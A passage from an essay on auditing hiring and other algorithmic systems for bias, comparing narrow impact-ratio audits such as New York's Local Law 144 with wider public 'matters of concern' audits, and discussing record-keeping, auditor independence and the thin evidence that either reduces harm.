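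| Threshold | Why it chose 50, and the impact ratio at 40, 50 and 60 | Whether a small change would have narrowed the gap |
| Use | Each time a recruiter overrode the model, and interviews and hires by group for each job | Whether people widened or narrowed the gap |
| Review | Who can change or stop the model, and what result obliges them to act | Whether anybody acted when that happened |

The entry for commuting distance would show that dropping it loses one correct prediction in every hundred and raises the impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.86. It would also record that the head of recruitment decided to keep distance, and why. An auditor who reads this can ask the head of recruitment whether the extra accuracy was worth the larger gap, without having to work out how many of the 15 points distance caused.

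Software can log every override and search, including the kind of search terms that nobody kept in Barcelona. These logs are more trustworthy than managers' written reasons, because a manager can record a respectable reason for a bad decision. Dating the reasons helps, because one recorded before the launch is more credible than one written after a complaint.

Companies may also be reluctant to keep such a record, since an applicant's lawyer would want the entry for commuting distance. The same incentive seems to keep New York employers from publishing their audits. A voluntary system would probably attract the companies with the least to hide, so a regulator would have to make the record compulsory and penalise missing entries.

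### Should an audit settle an argument or start one?

Geiger and colleagues would still find this too narrow. They use Bruno Latour's distinction between "matters of fact" and "matters of concern". People who treat an audit as a matter of fact want it to settle a specific question, and expect critics to drop their objections once a system passes. Those who treat it as a matter of concern use it to open a public argument about the institution, including which questions to ask.

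At Millbrook, an auditor could determine whether the impact ratio is above 0.8. Call-centre workers and rejected applicants might raise questions that would not come up in any test of the model, such as why so many people leave within a year and whether Millbrook should improve the job before it screens out people who seem likely to quit.

Outsiders can find biases that an audit limited to race and sex would miss. After users showed that Twitter's image-cropping software tended to crop out Black people's faces, the company held an open competition to find other faults. Participants found similar biases against images of elderly, disabled or heavy people, and against images containing Arabic script.

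Geiger and colleagues suggest that a regulator could collect material for such arguments, including code, data, records of internal debates and testimony from people affected by a system. They accept that a narrower audit can work when everyone agrees on the standards and the purpose of the system, but they say that an auditor who applies the usual standard when people disagree has taken a side.

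That is a fair criticism of audits, but regulators often have to act before people agree. A city can fairly fine an employer for not publishing an impact ratio for each job, because both sides can check whether the figure is there, but not for failing to hold a good enough public debate. Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum impact ratio, even though any number would be somewhat arbitrary. They would also apply the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result, and have employers file their reports in one public place. These changes would remove much of the discretion that makes clean reports easy to produce.

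Wider audits also take more work. ProPublica's reporters studied the use of COMPAS in one Florida county, and repeating that study everywhere courts use the tool would take a great deal of labour. Pymetrics, by contrast, could run its 0.8 test automatically on every new model. Geiger and colleagues welcome the inefficiency of wider audits because they think the technology industry moves too fast. But much of the work would fall on residents and campaigners, who usually have less time and money than the companies.

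Widening an audit's scope does not make it independent either. After Wilson and colleagues audited pymetrics, the company advertised the result as the work of third parties who had run their own tests, although it had paid for the audit and helped set its limits. Other researchers objected that a company will always prefer a narrow audit that it expects to pass. The conference that published the audit then began requiring authors to disclose conflicts of interest, and stated that it did not endorse any product. New York bars auditors who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the employer still hires the auditor. Having the government select auditors, a safeguard that Lam and colleagues list, would address the employer's control over that choice more directly.

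The biggest weakness of the case for wider audits is the lack of evidence that they reduce harm. Geiger and colleagues judge an audit by whether it helps the public hold institutions to account. It is hard to see how an audit could fail this test, since they count the attempts to audit ShotSpotter as a success even though the company's secrecy blocked a full audit. Their reason is that the secrecy motivated activists.

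The evidence for narrower audits is not much better. Wright and colleagues could not tell whether Local Law 144 had reduced discrimination. After Gender Shades, systems made clearly fewer errors on test photographs, but there was no clear improvement in how police or employers treated people. Better evidence would require measuring what happens to people before and after an audit. A city could test wider audits by introducing them in some agencies a year earlier than in others and comparing the results.
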